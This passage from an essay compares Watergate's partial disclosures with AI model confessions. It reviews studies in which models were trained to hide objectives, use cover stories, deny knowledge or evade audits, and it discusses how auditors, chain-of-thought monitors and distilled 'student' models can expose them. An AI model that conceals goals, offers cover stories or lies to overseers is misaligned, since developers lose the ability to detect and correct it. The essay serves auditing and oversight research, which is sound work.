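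Admitting that a secret exists is easier than revealing it. Li, Phuong and Tan divided each hidden objective into three details, repeated every interrogation ten times and counted a detail only if it came out at least five times. They recovered every detail in one of the four tasks but only 28 per cent in the worst. An investigator on that task would have learned that something was wrong but very little about what it was.

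The researchers also gave the model a harmless cover story to offer if it let slip that it had a second objective, much as Nixon had wanted to offer Chapin to the senators. The trained model used the cover story in 10 to 32 per cent of interrogations, depending on the task, but in three of the four tasks it revealed as much of the truth as before.

The training did not make the model less likely to carry out its secret task. It also made the model slightly less obedient to developers. When a developer's instruction conflicted with a user's, the model followed the developer's 61 per cent of the time, down from 72. Since the developer's instructions told it to keep the secret, some of its apparent honesty may have been disobedience, though Li, Phuong and Tan doubt that this was the main cause.

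A secret given to a model as an instruction is probably easier to extract than one trained into it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worked on the harder problem. According to Li, Phuong and Tan, the researchers used a flawed reward system to train a model with a hidden objective, then compared techniques for diagnosing it.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended this to 56 models. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or favouring a particular country. The researchers collected the questions that made the models confess and trained the models to answer them without revealing anything. They then had another AI model investigate each model and submit ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

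The investigator included a correct guess in 35.5 per cent of its attempts when it could only chat with the model. It succeeded in 58.0 per cent with the best additional tool, which generated many pieces of text for the model to continue. The models rarely confessed in either case. The investigator identified flattery, for example, mainly because it was visible in ordinary answers.

### Not knowing and not telling

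Senator Baker's question about what the president knew, and when, also applies to AI models, because an incomplete confession is deceptive only if the model could have said more. A model that withholds information can benefit from looking like one that doesn't have it, as Dye's silent managers do.

Ignorance is often a plausible explanation for a model's partial confession. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how models from six developers behaved in nine sets of tests, and asked each model to predict its own behaviour. The correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.04, where 1 would be perfect and 0 useless. It rose to 0.24 when they showed the models the exact test questions. But the models did just as well (0.28) when the same questions were about "capable AI agents in general", which suggests they had almost no private knowledge of themselves.

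The models were biased in their own favour, with estimates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. A confession may be more reliable than these predictions, because it concerns an answer the model has just produced and can still read.

Other models clearly do have the information they leave out. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studied models from Chinese developers, which are trained to avoid or misrepresent subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The researchers wrote 90 questions, with more than 1,500 verified facts as answers, and asked each question ten times. The models usually refused or gave false answers but occasionally answered correctly, which showed that they had the information.

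The same models were also good at recognising their own false answers. One model classified them nearly as well as an uncensored model did. Several techniques elicited more true information, but none eliminated the false answers.

Between these cases are models whose knowledge is hard to establish. Before the AuditBench models were trained to hide their secrets, those that had learned a behaviour from written descriptions of it readily described it when asked, but those that had learned it only from examples rarely did (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026, *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*). A denial from a model that learned by example may therefore be sincere, although it looks exactly like a lie.

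In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) reviewed seven families of test models that other researchers had used to study lying, and found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. Some may just have learned to give a particular answer to a particular question.

Another experiment by Li, Phuong and Tan suggests that confession training cannot make up for this kind of ignorance. They used difficult questions that the model answered wrongly with some confidence. When they taught it to call those answers false, which was correct but contradicted what it believed, it mostly stopped revealing hidden objectives in later tests. When they taught it to report its belief instead, much of that disclosure returned. The model seems to have learned to report what it believed, and such a report can omit anything it has not recognised.

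### Finding substitutes for Dean, the tapes and the Senate

Nixon's partial disclosures failed largely because other people and records could contradict them. Developers have rough equivalents of each.

| What exposed the White House | Nearest equivalent for a model | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders with separate interests | Other copies of the model, or new models trained on its answers | Copies may share the same motives and have nothing to gain by breaking ranks |
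| A recording made before the story | Activity logs and written reasoning | Logs show actions without reasons, and the reasoning may omit the real cause |
| Power to compel answers | Unlimited questioning, with a reward for honesty | A developer can always get an answer but cannot ensure that it is true |
| Time to compare accounts | Repeated questioning and repeated trials | The same falsehood may come back each time, and harm may come first |

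Developers can question thousands of copies of a model separately, but they cannot count on the copies to behave like Dean, Magruder and LaRue, who each risked his own prison sentence. A secret is harder to keep when more people know it, but ten copies that always make the same decision for the same reason are no more likely to reveal it than one.

A model trained on another model's answers might be more likely to disclose the other's hidden behaviour. Prasanna and colleagues had 14 of the AuditBench models, the "teachers", answer everyday requests. They used each teacher's answers to train a "student", starting from the same original model that the AuditBench team had used. The students admitted to the hidden behaviour in 16, 40 or 65 per cent of their answers, depending on how strongly the instructions encouraged disclosure, compared with 4, 7 and 22 per cent for the teachers. An outside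 model that read three answers to the most direct questions identified at least the subject of the hidden behaviour 78 per cent of the time for students and 38 per cent for teachers.

These are the best results from any point in each student's training. Some students confessed less as training continued, possibly because they acquired the secret first and the concealment later. False confessions are also a risk. A student trained on answers from a model with no planted secret almost never admitted to 12 of the 14 behaviours, but appeared to confess to each of the other two in up to 16.5 per cent of answers. The method also worked less well when the student came from a different original model.

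Such a student has no interests of its own to protect, so it resembles Dean only in disclosing what it knows. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes another kind of separate witness, an add-on to the model for honest reporting. Developers switch it off while the model does its main work, so training the add-on cannot change how the model behaves.

A witness that did not take part in the events may still be easier to mislead. When Li, Phuong and Tan asked their confession-trained model about tasks the original GPT-4.1 had carried out, it recovered fewer details and was worse at resisting the cover stories.

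Activity logs are the most dependable evidence, because the computer running the model can record each command and file, regardless of what the model later reports. But a log of the day trip would show only that an email was sent, not why.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this record is a closer parallel to the White House tapes. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 test models to hold a secret and deny it. One wrote in its reasoning that it knew the user was female, then told her that it had no information about her gender. A separate model that read such reasoning distinguished lies from honest answers with an accuracy of 0.82, where guessing would score 0.50. The three methods that did not use the written reasoning scored between 0.50 and 0.65.

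The comparison favours written reasoning, because Cooney and colleagues chose test models whose reasoning stated the secret. This is a little like judging the value of the tapes only from conversations in rooms with microphones. Some of what goes on inside a model never appears in its written reasoning. A model may also have read that developers monitor this reasoning, whereas Nixon and Haldeman soon stopped thinking about the microphones.

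Developers cannot assume this evidence will stay this useful. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* introduces a report, based partly on 25 expert interviews, about how oversight could deteriorate as models improve. Barak and colleagues see confessions as a possible safeguard because they worked even when the model wrote no reasoning. In their early comparisons, confessions helped in some cases, but a monitor that read them often did worse than one that read the reasoning. Those tests mostly checked whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, which suits confessions less well than a test of cheating would.

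Confessions could also help people decide which records to read, as Dean's testimony did despite the errors Neisser found in it. A model's confession might point an auditor to one suspicious command among thousands, even if it explained the command incorrectly.

A model has no Fifth Amendment right to refuse questions, and a developer doesn't need a judge's permission to ask them. But developers reward the model for honesty only during training. Once it is in use, nobody scores most of its confessions, so their accuracy depends on how well the honesty it learned in training persists.

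Unlike Ervin's committee, developers can also rerun events from just before the misconduct. They can change one fact, such as the 50 per cent limit in the sandbagging test, and see whether the model still gives wrong answers. If the wrong answers disappear, developers have evidence about the motive that does not depend on the confession. This takes time, though, and a model working unsupervised could do damage before anyone compared its accounts.

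### Does the comparison hold?

The main objection to the comparison is that researchers planted most of the secrets in these experiments and in many cases also trained or instructed the models to keep them. Prasanna and colleagues write that no existing test model reliably evades audits through its own strategy. Nixon and his aides, by contrast, chose what to hide and changed their plan as events went against them.

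If OpenAI is right that most false confessions come from confusion, it would usually be a mistake to suspect a model of a limited hangout. Developers who treated every omission as deceit might also train models to confess to things they had not done, and these invented offences can hide a real one as effectively as silence.

Watergate may also give people false confidence that the truth will come out, since it came out in 1974 after the participants turned on one another. Many models have no accomplice who could expose them, and a model that hides something alone is closer to Grossman's seller. The analogy also understates what developers can do, because they can copy a model and inspect its internals, while Sirica could do neither with Haldeman.

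The comparison depends less on human psychology than these objections suggest. Nixon's aides turned to a partial report because they saw no safe way to tell the whole truth. A model might learn to produce limited hangouts without fearing prison or planning to deceive, if training rewards incomplete reports more often than complete ones. That can happen whenever the grader struggles to check what is missing.

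OpenAI's confessions also raise the same problem of completeness as Watergate. They are supposed to list every instruction and every failure, which amounts to the claim of full disclosure that Nixon rehearsed for the senators. As with Milgrom's salesman, somebody has to be able to verify that claim, and a grader can confirm a fault the model reports much more easily than it can confirm that there are no others.

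The Watergate comparison is therefore more useful for deciding how to check a model's confession than for predicting whether a false one will fail. An auditor who knows the case has reason to look for a missing motive, ask who or what could contradict the account, and treat the first admission as a lead. The case doesn't show how often models admit a smaller fault to hide a worse one.

Researchers could test for partial confessions by leading a model to commit a minor violation and a serious one in the same task. They would confirm from its reasoning or from repeated trials that it had registered both, then count how often it admitted only the minor one. The cover stories that Li, Phuong and Tan used come close to this, but they were harmless inventions, whereas Segretti's dirty tricks had really happened.
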